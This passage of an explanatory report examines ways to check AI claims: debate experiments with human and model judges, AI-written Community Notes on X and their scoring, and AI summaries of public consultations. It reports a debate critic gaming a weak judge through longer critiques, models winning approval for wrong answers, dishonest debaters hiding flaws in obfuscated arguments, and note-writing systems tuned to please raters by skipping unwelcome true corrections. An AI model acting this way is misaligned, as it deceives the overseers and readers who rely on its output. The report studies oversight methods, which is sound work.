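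But the experiment made the adviser wrong about half the time, much more often than a good chatbot would be on most questions. Judges were right in 84% of the sessions with a correct adviser and 37% of those with an incorrect one. If those rates held, an adviser that was right more than about 70% of the time would have beaten the debate. Debate looks most useful as a safeguard when nobody knows how reliable the adviser is, or when the adviser's owner has an interest in the answer.

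### Claims about unfamiliar science

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, collected 507 human judgements on subjects about which most people have only weak opinions, such as supersonic aircraft and quantum computers. Participants chose between two statements, for example that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or that it only funded research into them. They then read a finished debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again.

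In the main debate group, 38 of 92 people (41.3%) were right before the debate and 53 (57.6%) were right afterwards. In the group with a single adviser, the number of people who were right fell from 41 to 39 out of 80, but average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale.

The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, which left it more room to improve, and its final result of 53 right out of 92 is not clearly better than guessing. Another 232 people read the same kind of debate before a group discussion. Across all 324 readers, the share with the right answer rose from 48% to 59%, as 58 people corrected a mistake and 25 gave up a right answer. This gain of about ten points is smaller than the debate group's sixteen, but the evidence for it is much stronger.

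Carro and colleagues also claim that the benefit transfers to related questions, but the data don't support this. Such transfer would be valuable because nobody can stage a debate on every claim. They had 89 people read a debate on one question and then answer a different question on the same subject. The share of right answers was 50.6% before the debate and 58.4% after it.

The 50.6% and the 58.4% come from different questions, so the second set may have been easier. The 58.4% should be compared with guessing instead. The p-value reported for that comparison is 1.0 after correction for the number of tests in the study, so the result offers no evidence against guessing. Even without the correction, guessing would produce a result at least this far from 50% about one time in seven. The plausible range for the true share is 49% to 67%.

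The argument for transfer is that readers scored about the same on the related question as other readers did on the debated one. But the groups were so small that the true scores could differ by more than ten points in either direction, so the experiment doesn't show whether debate helps with related questions.

### Juries

Irving and colleagues suggested that several judges might do better than one. Carro and colleagues tested this by sorting people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and counting their votes. The groups were formed only for the analysis, so their members never met. A simple majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting each vote by the judge's stated confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%, the latter being the highest final score for any of the study's methods with human judges.

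Voting amplifies whatever the judges already tend to believe. If each of three judges is right with probability p, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right with probability 3p² − 2p³. Voting therefore raises 60% accuracy to about 65% but lowers 40% accuracy to about 35%. A jury helps once the debate has brought most judges to the right answer. If most judges still hold a misconception after the debate, a larger jury is more likely to endorse it.

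People who discussed the debate in small groups for three to ten minutes were no more accurate afterward. They were right 63.0% of the time before the discussion and 62.2% after it, while their confidence rose from 66 to 71.

### When a model is the judge

People can't read a debate for every answer a chatbot gives, so many researchers use weaker AI models as judges. The results are mixed. Carro and colleagues gave their debates to several models:

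| Judge | Correct before the debate | Correct after it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. Carro and colleagues think debate helps most when it gives the judge new information, and these models already had many of the facts. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) similarly found that debate on code and logic helped only if the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

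Rahman and colleagues had better results. They had GPT-4o simulate judges by giving it the ages, politics and COVID-19 views of their human participants. After a debate, the simulated judges were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the participants.

Discussion among copies of one model can make minority members abandon right answers more often than wrong ones, which is a problem for anyone who wants to automate a jury. In panels of seven copies of one model, minority members gave up right answers 16.5% of the time and wrong answers only 8.6% of the time. The pattern reversed in panels of different models with different assigned backgrounds, where minority members gave up right answers 11.1% of the time and wrong answers 27.8% of the time.

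### Winning without being right

AI systems rewarded for persuading a judge may learn easier ways to win than being right. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) observed this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise the solutions, with a weaker model as judge. In early runs, the judge favoured length, so the critic's criticisms grew longer until it won almost every time.

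Limiting critiques to 150 words stopped this, and debate then worked better than training without a critic. Without a critic, accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell as the model learned to win approval for wrong solutions. With a critic, it peaked at 74.7% and stayed high. When the researchers made the judge weaker still, an extra round of debate compensated. But they admit that short critiques can't make subtle points, and they think that without a restriction of this kind, models will probably exploit the judge by default.

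Irving and colleagues worried that human judges would show belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by one's existing beliefs rather than by its logic. They hoped that the opposing system would expose any trick and that judges would improve with practice. They also wanted judges to reward a system for admitting ignorance if it could show that the question was too hard to settle.

The publisher of a transcript can mislead readers without the debaters' help by choosing which debates to publish. Judges in the COVID-19 experiment were wrong in about three of every ten debates. At that rate, a company defending a false claim in ten debates would have a 97% chance of winning at least one, which it could then publish. A public log that recorded every debate before the judge decided would make this much harder. The log would not help if both debaters were copies of a model that had learned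 the false claim, because neither would object to it.

### Flaws that neither side can find

Bob beat Alice because Bob knew which half of the total was false. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano tested debates between people on physics questions and found that a dishonest debater can often take this advantage away by building a long argument with a fatal flaw whose location neither side knows. They call this an obfuscated argument.

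Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that it is composite, but nobody had factored it. A dishonest debater who wants to call it prime picks some number X and makes two separate claims, that RSA-2048 has no prime factor less than X and that it has none greater than X. The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false but can't say which without doing much of the work of factoring it.

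Barnes and Christiano don't think this argument would fool anyone for long. But in the physics debates, they could not find a reliable way to tell dishonest arguments from honest ones, which were often just as long and also depended on every step. If one of an argument's thousand steps is false, a judge who checks twenty at random has a 2% chance of finding it. A consultant's forecast for a new motorway could easily contain a thousand assumptions, and its critics may be sure that the total is wrong without being able to say why.

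Barnes and Christiano found remedies for simpler tricks. For example, to counter a debater that keeps changing what a statement meant, they save a copy of the debater when it makes the statement, and the opponent can question that copy later. They had no remedy for obfuscated arguments.

Theorists have since designed a version called prover–estimator debate, in which an honest system can win without much more computing than its opponent. It works only if, roughly, small errors about parts of an argument do not overturn the conclusion. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou describe the first complete working version with language models. They matched the rewards carefully to the theory but still found misaligned incentives. Other researchers train models to write solutions that are easier to check.

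If the debaters in a public transcript can't narrow their dispute to a step that a reader can check, the claim should stay undetermined, however confident either system sounds.

### Debating what is already settled

A debate gives both answers the same space, which can make a false claim seem credible. Carro and colleagues' data suggest how large this effect might be. Of the 157 people in the pooled groups who were right before the debate, 25 (16%) changed to the wrong answer, while 58 (35%) of the 167 who were wrong changed to the right one. The debates improved accuracy overall because about half the readers started out wrong.

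If 90 readers in 100 already had the right answer to a question, a debate with the same rates would talk about 14 of them out of it and correct only three or four of the other ten, leaving 79 who were right. The real loss would probably be smaller, since the rates come from people judging unfamiliar subjects, many of whom must have been guessing. Still, the calculation is a good reason not to stage debates on questions that most readers already answer correctly, such as whether vaccines contain microchips.

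Systems in a debate don't have to disagree. Under Irving and colleagues' rules, both may give the same answer, so neither has to lie. Rahman's and Carro's teams assigned the sides to measure how often the truth wins. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, the critic chooses whether to agree with the proposed answer. A transcript in which a second system looked for an objection and found none would suit a settled question better than a debate with assigned sides, although readers would have to trust that the system searched thoroughly.

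### Disputes about values

All these experiments used questions with known answers. Carro and colleagues say they avoided politically polarised topics partly because these often have no agreed truth against which to score the judges. That is reasonable for an experiment, but it excludes much of what people argue about in public.

A debate about the bus lane could involve both a factual question, whether it shortened journeys, and a value judgment, whether saving passengers three minutes justifies losing forty parking spaces. Two systems could debate the value judgment honestly for hours without exposing an error. A jury's vote on that transcript would be closer to an opinion poll than to a finding. The transcript could still be useful if it separated the two questions, so that residents could argue about parking without also having to argue about journey times.

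Even factual disputes can be hard to settle by debate. The case for the bus lane might combine timings, passenger counts and a survey, none of which is convincing alone. Debaters examine one of these at a time, so a critic can win by showing that each is weak. Irving and colleagues propose that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that a critic could attack only the overconfident ones. They add that people often find such probabilistic arguments hard to judge.

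### What a debate costs

A debate takes much less computing than a cryptographic proof of inference. Each of Carro and colleagues' debates took six model calls, three for each side, and produced at most 600 words, which most people can read in about three minutes. Two calls may be enough, because *When does debate help a weak judge?* found that an answer and one critique worked as well as a debate with rebuttals. However, Kenton and colleagues' weakest judges did need the extra round.

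Human judges cost far more. Rahman and colleagues' sessions averaged about 11 minutes, and Carro and colleagues paid the readers in their main debate group about £17 an hour. At those rates, a careful judgement would cost around £3, and a jury of three around £9, which is trivial for a claim that might decide a council vote. But judging each of the 98,020 claims in Xu and colleagues' audit of Google's Overviews once would take nearly 18,000 hours. Someone would have to choose which claims deserve a debate, and whoever did so would have a good deal of power over what the public gets to examine.

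### Reading a debate and taking part in one

Rahman and colleagues' judges could question the debaters in each round, while Carro and colleagues' judges read a finished text. Both groups improved, so questioning the debaters doesn't seem to be essential. The two studies can't show how much it adds, because they differ in too many other ways and neither tested the same debate with and without questioning. Carro and colleagues' comparison of debate with a single adviser has a similar problem, because judges could question the adviser in a live chat but couldn't question the debaters. They still did better with the debate, which makes that result more striking but harder to explain.

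A reader of a finished transcript can't add information that the debate left out. Suppose the neighbour from the bus-lane example reads a debate in which neither system mentions that the schools were on holiday during the second set of measurements. The neighbour knows about the holiday, which could change the verdict, but can't bring it up as they could have with one question in a live session.

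A publisher could fix much of this by letting readers submit objections and rerunning the debate when someone raises a new one. The saved copies that Barnes and Christiano use for cross-examination would also let a reader ask a debater weeks later to clarify a statement. Contesting a transcript this way takes local knowledge and a few minutes of reading but no technical training, unlike contesting a Lean file or a calibration set. None of the experiments so far has let readers do this.

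## AI-written notes that the public rates

Users of X can already vote down notes written by AI systems, whereas readers can't yet change the result of an AI debate. In the site's Community Notes programme, which started in January 2021 as Birdwatch, volunteers add short notes to posts they consider misleading. X shows a note to everyone only if volunteers who usually disagree with one another rate it helpful. AI systems have also been able to propose notes since September 2025, but only people may rate them. Meta, which owns Facebook, uses the same standard of agreement for its own version, according to its *Community Notes*.

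The news site Indicator found that AI systems wrote 11% of the notes that X showed in December 2025 and about 18% in early January. By May 2026, it found, eight AI accounts were writing 50.3%. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest detailed count, which covers June. One AI system, the Community Writer, wrote 52% of the notes shown that month, and 59% of the posts with a shown note had at least one by an AI system.

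Miller and colleagues run Community Notes at SpaceXAI, the company behind X and its chatbot Grok, and the Community Writer is their product. In May, Indicator attributed the AI notes to a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers. But in October, DiResta (2026) reported in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* that X itself runs the six accounts that dominate AI note writing.

### From proposal to display

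1. Users request a note on a post, or ask Grok under the post whether it is true. X gathers these posts into feeds for AI writers.
2. An AI writer looks for evidence and submits a note of up to 280 characters, which must include a link.
3. Volunteers see the proposed note, with a label identifying it as AI-written, and rate it "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful".
4. A scoring program uses the ratings to decide whether X shows the note, rejects it or leaves it undecided.

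Anyone can run an AI writer, but a new one must first pass automatic tests on 50 practice notes. At least 95% of its links must open, and separate programs check for abuse and for opinion in place of fact. Raters, rather than the tests, judge whether the linked page supports the note.

X then limits how many notes an AI writer can propose each day, based on its hit rate. To calculate the hit rate, X subtracts the number of the writer's notes that were rejected from the number that were shown, then divides by the writer's total number of notes. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows the maximum of 500. Human contributors average about 1.4% on notes with enough ratings to count, which would allow an AI writer five notes a day.

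### How the program scores a note

Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the original scoring rule, which is still the core of the system. It treats "helpful" as 1 and "not helpful" as 0, and X now counts "somewhat helpful" as 0.5. The rule predicts each rating as

μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

- μ is the overall mean, which reflects how generous raters are in general.
- i_u is the rater term, which is higher for people who rate most notes helpful.
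- i_n is the note term, the part of a note's appeal that viewpoint and generosity don't explain.
- f_u and f_n are the viewpoints of the rater and the note. Their product is positive if the two are on the same side and negative if they are on opposite sides.

The program infers raters' viewpoints from their past ratings, without data on their politics. Li and Bakker (2026) say in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* that the resulting scale closely matches the political left and right.

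The program chooses all these numbers together to make the following total as small as possible:

sum of (actual rating − predicted rating)² + 0.15 × (sum of the squares of μ, i_u and i_n) + 0.03 × (sum of the squares of f_u and f_n)

The last two parts penalize large numbers. Because the penalty on the note term is five times the penalty on viewpoints, the program explains as much of the ratings as it can by viewpoint before using the note term. In the 2022 version, X showed notes with a note term of at least 0.40, rejected those at −0.08 or below, and left the rest undecided.

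Suppose somebody posts that the bus lane changed nothing, and contributors propose three notes in reply. The raters are either bus passengers, with a viewpoint of +1, or drivers, with a viewpoint of −1. To simplify the arithmetic, we set μ to 0.2 and every rater term to 0.

| Note | Passengers' ratings | Drivers' ratings | Average rating | Note term | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated only by passengers | 10 helpful | None | 1.00 | 0.13 | No |
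| Loved by passengers, rejected by drivers | 8 helpful | 2 not helpful | 0.80 | 0.29 | No |
| Mildly liked by both | 4 helpful, 4 somewhat | 1 helpful, 1 somewhat | 0.75 | 0.54 | Yes |

Only the note with the lowest average passes. For the note that drivers rejected, passengers' ratings are 0.8 above the mean, so i_n + f_n should be about 0.8. Drivers' ratings are 0.2 below the mean, so i_n − f_n should be about −0.2. This gives a viewpoint term f_n of 0.5 and a note term i_n of 0.3, which the penalties reduce to 0.29. For the mildly liked note, both sums should be 0.55, so the viewpoint term is close to zero and the note term is close to 0.55.

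The note that only passengers rated fails because no drivers have rated it. The program could account for its perfect ratings with a note term of 0.8, at a penalty of 0.15 × 0.8² = 0.096. Attributing 0.67 to viewpoint and only 0.13 to the note term lowers the penalty to 0.016. Ten more high ratings from passengers would hardly change this, but a few from drivers would.

Wojcik and colleagues compared this rule with an older one that showed any note with at least 84% helpful votes. In a survey, people who saw notes chosen by the new rule were 41% less likely to agree with the misleading post, versus 22% for the old rule. The team had used the same survey to pick the new rule, and picking a rule this way tends to overstate its effect. In a later survey, which also included notes with lower scores, the effect was 26%.

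### What outsiders can check

The certificate for a note is its set of ratings, and the checker is the scoring program. X publishes both. According to X's *Open-source code*, anyone can download the data, run `python main.py` and get a file of scores and statuses that matches what X shows. For an exact match, the program's first stage needs data an hour older than the second stage's, though this makes very little difference. X releases the data about two days late, so an outsider can audit a decision later but not while a post is going viral.

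A successful check establishes that the ratings give the note its status under X's rule, but not that the ratings came from independent people or that the note is true. If the passengers and drivers all think that bus times fell because of the lane, and none of them knows that the schools were on holiday, a note repeating the mistake can pass easily. Readers will mostly take a note under a post as a correction of fact, so the specification gap here is the difference between raters agreeing on a note and the note being true.

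The two often coincide. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Allen and colleagues, who examined notes about COVID-19 vaccines and found 97% of them entirely accurate. People wrote those notes before AI writers joined.

### AI notes against human notes

Li and Bakker, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ran their own AI writer from November 2025 to January 2026 and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* covers all 24 active AI accounts and all human notes from September 2025 to March 2026.

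| | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Shown (Li and Bakker, same posts) | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Rejected (Li and Bakker, same posts) | 1.1% | 4.1% |
| Shown (R Street Institute, all posts) | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Rejected (R Street Institute, all posts) | 2.3% | 4.1% |
| Median time from note to verdict (R Street Institute) | 6.0 hours | 6.3 hours |
| Ratings used per shown note (R Street Institute) | 304 | 908 |

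The two studies disagree about whether X shows AI-written or human-written notes more often, and neither figure is a fair test of quality. R Street Institute's comparison favours the AI writers because they worked from posts on which users had already asked for a note, while people write about whatever they like. Li and Bakker's comparison favours the human writers. X gave AI writers a post only after enough users had flagged it, so on posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first. The human notes collected a median of 51 ratings, against 22 for the AI notes, and notes with few ratings get lower scores.

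To correct for this, Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes then averaged a higher score, 0.21 against 0.18. Raters were also more likely to say that the AI notes used neutral language and cited good sources.

The size of the advantage varied with raters' politics. On the scale from 0 to 1, neutral and left-leaning raters scored AI notes about 0.10 higher than human ones. For right-leaning raters, Li and Bakker's estimates imply an advantage of only about 0.01, which could be chance, although their summary says that AI notes did better across the political spectrum.

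AI writers are now faster than they were in that test. X has added larger feeds that include posts with fewer requests. The median post enters the largest feed about three hours after publication, compared with ten hours for the smallest. In June 2026, when the Community Writer and someone else both proposed a note on a post, the Community Writer was first 60% of the time.

Nobody seems to have published a large comparison of how accurate AI and human notes are, and helpfulness ratings can't replace one. Individual errors are easy to find. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) describes an AI note that dated an event in Trump's second term to "after Trump's presidency ended in January 2021". Raters kept that note off the site. More often, raters object that an AI note is unnecessary, which was a reason for about half of the "not helpful" ratings in R Street Institute's data. For example,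 one AI writer corrected a pop-culture joke.

### What a note does to sharing

Wojcik and colleagues randomly chose which Twitter users could see notes. Those who saw a note were 25% to 34% less likely to like or repost the post than those who didn't. Later studies of live posts found larger effects. Miller and colleagues cite a study by Slaughter and colleagues, in which reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared, and one by Chuai and colleagues, in which notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 62% on average.

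These effects start only when the note appears, and most people see a post in its first hours. ISD's *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025) reports a median delay of more than 15 hours between a misleading post and its note. If a post has already had 80% of its reposts by then, a 46% drop in the rest prevents only about 9% of the total. In ISD's sample of popular false claims about Hurricanes Helene and Milton, only 10% received a visible note, after an average of 46 hours. The hurricanes struck in 2024, before AI writers joined, and the Community Writer has probably shortened such delays. But it can't shorten the wait for the raters, and in R Street Institute's data one verdict in ten took about 45 hours or more.

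### Corrections that never appear

The rule that blocks one camp's propaganda also blocks true notes that one camp dislikes. During the 2026 mayoral election in Los Angeles, an influencer posted screenshots of the Associated Press's changing vote counts as evidence of fraud, and Elon Musk, who owns X, amplified the allegation. The governor, the AP and law enforcement all disputed it. According to DiResta, people and AI systems proposed notes citing these rebuttals, but none of the notes passed.

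Before the midterm elections that November, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, looked for notes on posts that spread false claims about the vote. EconoTimes' *NewsGuard Says X Left 93.1% of False Midterm Claims Unflagged* (2026) reports that it found notes on only 13 of them. NewsGuard's figure doesn't show how many of the other posts lacked a note because the camps disagreed, and how many because nobody proposed one or too few people rated it.

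Better writing helps somewhat. In R Street Institute's data, X showed 15.8% of AI notes about politics and 5.7% of human ones, although the choice of posts probably explains part of this gap. DiResta, who runs an AI program that writes notes on election rumours, found that evidence can be as hard to get as agreement among raters. Many state and local government websites block automated visitors, and officials often answer rumours on Facebook, where the program can't read their replies. The program then has to wait until a journalist reports what the official said.

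An undecided note is a kind of abstention, but unlike Jülich's "Undetermined" it is invisible to most readers. They see a post without a note and can't tell whether raters found nothing wrong with it, couldn't agree or never looked.

### Blocking notes and pleasing raters

An organised group from one camp can't easily push a note through, because the note also needs good ratings from the other side. The group could have some of its accounts rate like opponents for a few months so that X assigns them the opposite viewpoint. Blocking a note is much easier. If two more drivers join the example and mark the mildly liked note "not helpful", its note term falls from 0.54 to 0.36 and X no longer shows it, even though ten of its twelve raters found it at least somewhat helpful. Real notes usually attract more ratings, so blocking one would take more accounts.

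To exclude bad raters, the 2022 rules ignored anyone whose early ratings matched the eventual verdict less than 66% of the time and anyone whose own notes had scored badly. Together the two filters removed about half of all raters, presumably including some honest people who often disagree with the majority. But the 66% test counted only ratings of notes that the program had labelled helpful or not helpful, so a group that kept a good note undecided was not penalised for it. Organised attempts to influence the notes seem to have happened already, since Indicator's *AI Community Notes tracker* lists an investigation into "a pro-Conservative influence operation on Community Notes".

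AI writers can also learn what raters like. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025), which proposed that both humans and AI write notes, recommended using ratings to improve the models. The Community Writer does this at several points.

1. One model predicts which posts will get a shown note, and the system skips most of the others.
2. Two versions of Grok write drafts. SpaceXAI trained one of them on past notes and ratings.
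3. Other models discard drafts that raters would probably not find helpful.
4. After submission, the system deletes notes with poor early ratings, sometimes after only three.

Such training probably makes notes clearer and more neutral. It also rewards a system for avoiding true corrections that one camp will reject, because those corrections use up its daily limit and lower its hit rate. Miller and colleagues report that, in the largest feed, the first filter dropped about a quarter of the posts that had a human-written note shown on them. Raters can vote down a bad note, but they can't vote on the AI writer's decision to skip a post.

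That matters more now that X's own system writes half the notes. X says that notes "do not represent X's viewpoint" and that its staff can't edit them. The Community Writer has public code and faces the same limits as other AI writers, but SpaceXAI still chooses its training data and instructions. Bias in its choice of posts to correct would not show up in any single note. Someone would have to compare thousands of notes to detect it, which the public data makes possible.

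### The volunteers' time

AI systems can write notes much faster than people can rate them. AI writers submitted 93 notes in September 2025 and 8,109 in February 2026. A note generally needs at least ten ratings before X will show it. In June 2026, 54% of undecided notes had fewer than ten.

R Street Institute assumes that a rating takes a minute and a half. At that speed, volunteers spent about 7.6 hours on ratings for each AI note that X showed, including time on notes that failed, and about 22.7 hours for each human note that X showed. They also spent about 6,900 hours over seven months rating AI notes as unnecessary.

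The daily limits and early deletions are meant to protect raters' time, and they seem to work for the Community Writer, whose notes received only 22% of all ratings in June. It is less clear whether people will keep volunteering. Indicator counted 30,000 to 40,000 active note writers a month in 2024 and found that the number fell for most of 2025. R Street Institute found that the number of notes written by people stayed fairly stable after AI writers arrived. If people left, the remaining raters would have more influence, and X would have fewer notes that its own system didn't write.

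### Rejecting a note

A contributor can challenge an AI note without technical training, either by rating it or by proposing a better one. The author of a post can also ask for additional review of a note attached to it. These challenges can change what millions of people see. Someone who hasn't joined the programme can read the notes and report abuse, but their opinion doesn't count towards a note's score.

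A proposed note can mislead people even if it is never approved. In October 2025 an AI writer proposed a note saying that an MSNBC video of a protest in Boston was from 2017. The video was current, and the note was never approved. But contributors can see proposed notes, and screenshots of this one spread. Senator Ted Cruz repeated the false claim in a now-deleted post, and people accused MSNBC of manipulation. People who saw only a screenshot could not tell that the note was an unapproved draft.

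The scoring rule is harder to challenge than a note. Any programmer can test a threshold of 0.35 or a smaller penalty on the note term, and publish the notes that would have appeared. X accepts suggestions for other scoring methods outside its core algorithm, but it develops the real program internally and decides alone whether to change it.

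## AI summaries of what the public said

The volunteers on X judge one note at a time, but a council that receives 4,000 comments on its bus lane has to reduce them to a few findings, such as "most residents want to keep the lane". Governments now use AI for this. The resulting claims are about the public, so anyone who commented is an expert on one part of the claim, their own view.

### From comments to findings

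In 2025 Warren County, Kentucky, asked people around Bowling Green what they wanted for the area over the next 25 years. Gizmodo's *A Kentucky Town Experimented With AI* describes how residents anonymously submitted ideas and voted on one another's through Polis, an open-source polling platform. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, turned 3,940 ideas and over a million votes from nearly 8,000 people into a public report, according to Jigsaw's *Reimagining the Town Hall Meeting for the AI Age*. Its software uses a language model to identify topics, sort the ideas into them, and summarise the ideas and the votes.

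A finding made this way is based on sentences that residents wrote and votes that a program can count. But only about one in ten Bowling Green residents took part, and they chose to do so. The votes can support the claim that "most participants agree", but newspapers will easily turn that into "most residents agree".

The UK government's Consult tool handles ordinary written responses, which come without votes.

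1. A language model reads all the responses to a question and proposes a list of themes.
2. The officials running the consultation add, merge or delete themes.
3. A language model labels each response with the themes it raises.
4. A dashboard counts the labels and lets officials open the responses behind each count.

The certificate for "318 people raised parking" is the list of 318 responses, which anyone with access could read to check the claim. However, Consult words its themes neutrally, according to DSIT's official transparency record, *Consult*. A theme called "journey times" would include both people who found the buses faster and people who found them slower. A separate step estimates whether each response agrees with the proposal, so a reader who sees only the count could easily mistake a topic people mentioned for something they asked for.

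### Who checked the labels

Evaluators score these tools with F1, a measure that penalises both missing and unnecessary labels. If Consult gives a response two correct labels and misses a third, all its labels are right but it has found only two-thirds of the themes. F1 combines these two proportions into a score of 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match.

In *Consult Evaluation*, Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025) tested Consult on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures. *Consult Evaluation* (2025) by the Incubator for AI, the government team that built the tool, covers a consultation on disability benefits, for which 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) covers a separate tool.

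| Comparison | Did the reviewers see the AI's labels first? | Identical labels | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consult and a reviewer, Scotland | Yes | 60% | 0.76 |
| Consult and a reviewer, benefits | Yes | 73% | 0.82 |
| Two reviewers, benefits | Yes | 65% | 0.71 |
| Transport tool and people, live use | Yes | Not given | 0.93 |
| Transport tool and people, blind test | No | Not given | 0.75 |

The Incubator for AI concludes that Consult agrees with reviewers more than they agree with one another. The figures show this, but the test's design favours that result because all the reviewers were correcting Consult's draft. If two reviewers each change a different 20 of 100 labels, each still agrees with the draft on 80, but they agree with each other on only 60. The transport tool's scores also suggest that people tend to accept what the AI has already written, although its two tests used different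 questions.

A theme missing from the list is a more serious problem than a wrong label. In the blind test, the transport tool found about 75% of the themes that people had found. In Scotland, reviewers marked 793 responses "Other", meaning that no listed theme fitted, while Consult marked 47. Some of the reviewers' "Other" labels were mistakes or a way to flag a negative comment. But in about a third of the cases where reviewers added "Other", they also removed "No reason given". Consult had recorded these people as giving no reason when they had given one that wasn't on its list.

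Reviewers chose "None of the above" for 4.5% of responses on benefits. The Incubator for AI takes this as a sign that the list missed nothing common, which seems fair, but 4.5% is still about 3,200 responses. The Incubator also found no difference in Consult's performance between people with and without a disability.

Officials care most about which themes come first, and the rankings usually changed little after review. On one Scottish question, however, the reviewers' corrections changed the order. Consult's top theme fell from 318 responses to 250, while its second rose from 277 to 329.

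### Real comments, missing people

A summary can be unfair even if every label and link is correct. A council could publish five findings, each supported by a hundred genuine comments, and leave out the comments from everyone who lost a disabled parking bay. A reader who followed all 500 links would not discover the omission.

Canada's consultation on its AI strategy shows how hard such gaps are to measure. The industry ministry, ISED, used several language models to sort 64,600 responses from about 11,300 people. ISED's *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026) reports "at least a 90% success rate" in categorizing responses and acknowledges that some of its text comes directly from the AI system. It gives no counts for its findings, but ISED published the responses, so outsiders could compare them with the summary.

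Mahajan (2026), in *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation*, compared people's answers about education and public trust with a summary of them. Software turned each answer, and each of the summary's six sentences on the topic, into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning. Each person's score was the similarity between their answer and the closest sentence. Mahajan counted people as excluded if they scored more than one standard deviation below the average, as 16.9% of 2,496 people did on education and 15.3% of 2,757 did on trust.

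Those two percentages reveal little, because about 16% of scores in any bell-shaped distribution fall that far below the average, however good the summary is. The makeup of the excluded people is more informative. They included 88% of a group of 193 who distrusted technology and its oversight, but none of the 335 who wrote about workforce skills.

The measure makes mistakes about groups too. It counted half of a group labelled "Trust through Transparency and Regulation" as excluded, although the summary on that topic begins with the statement that trust "hinges on transparency, accountability and robust governance". Mahajan accepts that a low score can mean either that the summary left someone out or that it put their point in more general terms, and treats a low score as a reason to investigate.

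Mahajan also found that 77% of the education summary's key phrases appeared in people's answers, while only 13% of the answers' key phrases appeared in the summary. A six-sentence summary could not hold most of the answers' 2,272 key phrases, so Mahajan goes too far in calling this pattern inconsistent with good-faith compression. The figures do show that links are a poor test of fairness, because links can confirm the 77% but can't show what the summary left out.

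*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) offers evidence that depends less on Mahajan's cutoff. Researchers collected 1,000 opinions on each of two questions and asked people whether theirs was a minority view. Every model tested wrote summaries that represented people who said they held a minority view less well than everyone else.

### Twenty people and one statement

Justified representation, a standard from voting theory, can turn the complaint "you left us out" into something a program can check. If n people take part and the summary has room for k statements, a group of n/k people is large enough to deserve one. The summary fails if the members of such a group all support the same statement but none of them supports any statement in the summary. *Generative Social Choice* (2023) tried out the case of 100 people and five statements, where the group size is 20.

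Suppose 100 residents vote on seven statements about the bus lane, and the council publishes the five most popular.

| Statement | Supporters | Published? |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the lane | 60 | Yes |
| Run more buses | 55 | Yes |
| Make the lane longer | 50 | Yes |
| Use cameras to keep cars out | 45 | Yes |
| Plant trees beside it | 40 | Yes |
| Restore the disabled parking bays | 22 | No |
| Scrap the lane | 18 | No |

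All the support for the published statements comes from the same 60 people. Another 22 people want only to have the parking bays back, and the other 18 want only to scrap the lane. Every published figure is correct, but the list fails because it includes no statement that the 22 support.

The certificate of this failure is the statement about parking bays and the names of any 20 of its supporters. A checker looks up 120 votes to confirm that each of the 20 supports that statement and none of the five published statements. Showing that a list passes takes more work, because the checker needs everyone's votes on every statement.

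The council can always meet the standard by publishing the statement with the most supporters, setting those people aside, and repeating the process with the people who remain. As long as 20 of the remaining people agree on an unpublished statement, each choice sets aside at least 20 more, so five choices would cover all 100. In the example, this method picks "Keep the lane", then the parking bays, then "Scrap the lane", which covers everyone and leaves two places free.

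Passing guarantees little, however. If three of the 22 also liked the trees, only 19 would have no published statement, and the original list would pass. A council that published three statements instead of five would raise the group size to 34 and could leave out the parking bays. If an AI system wrote "The council should listen to residents" and all 100 participants supported it, any list containing it would pass. *Generative Social Choice* proposes a stronger standard, balanced justified representation, which assigns each published statement an equal share of the participants, so that a platitude on a list of five could represent only 20 people.

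The standard also differs from X's rule for notes, which is based on agreement between opposing camps. Under this standard, two statements that contradict each other can both merit inclusion.

### Auditing the questions put to experts

*Question the Questions* (De, Gelauff and colleagues, 2025) used this standard to audit 12 sessions from three deliberative polls, events at which members of the public discuss policy and question experts. Participants proposed 48 to 293 questions per session, and a moderator chose 7 to 11 of them to put to the experts.

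Nobody had voted on the questions, so the researchers had to estimate support. They treated each proposed question as one participant and assumed that this participant would prefer the questions most similar to their own, again measuring similarity with embeddings. A list fails if every member of a large enough group is closer to the same unchosen question than any member is to any chosen one. The list's score is the size of the largest such group divided by n/k, and a score above 1 means the list fails. The council's list above would score 22/20, or 1.1.

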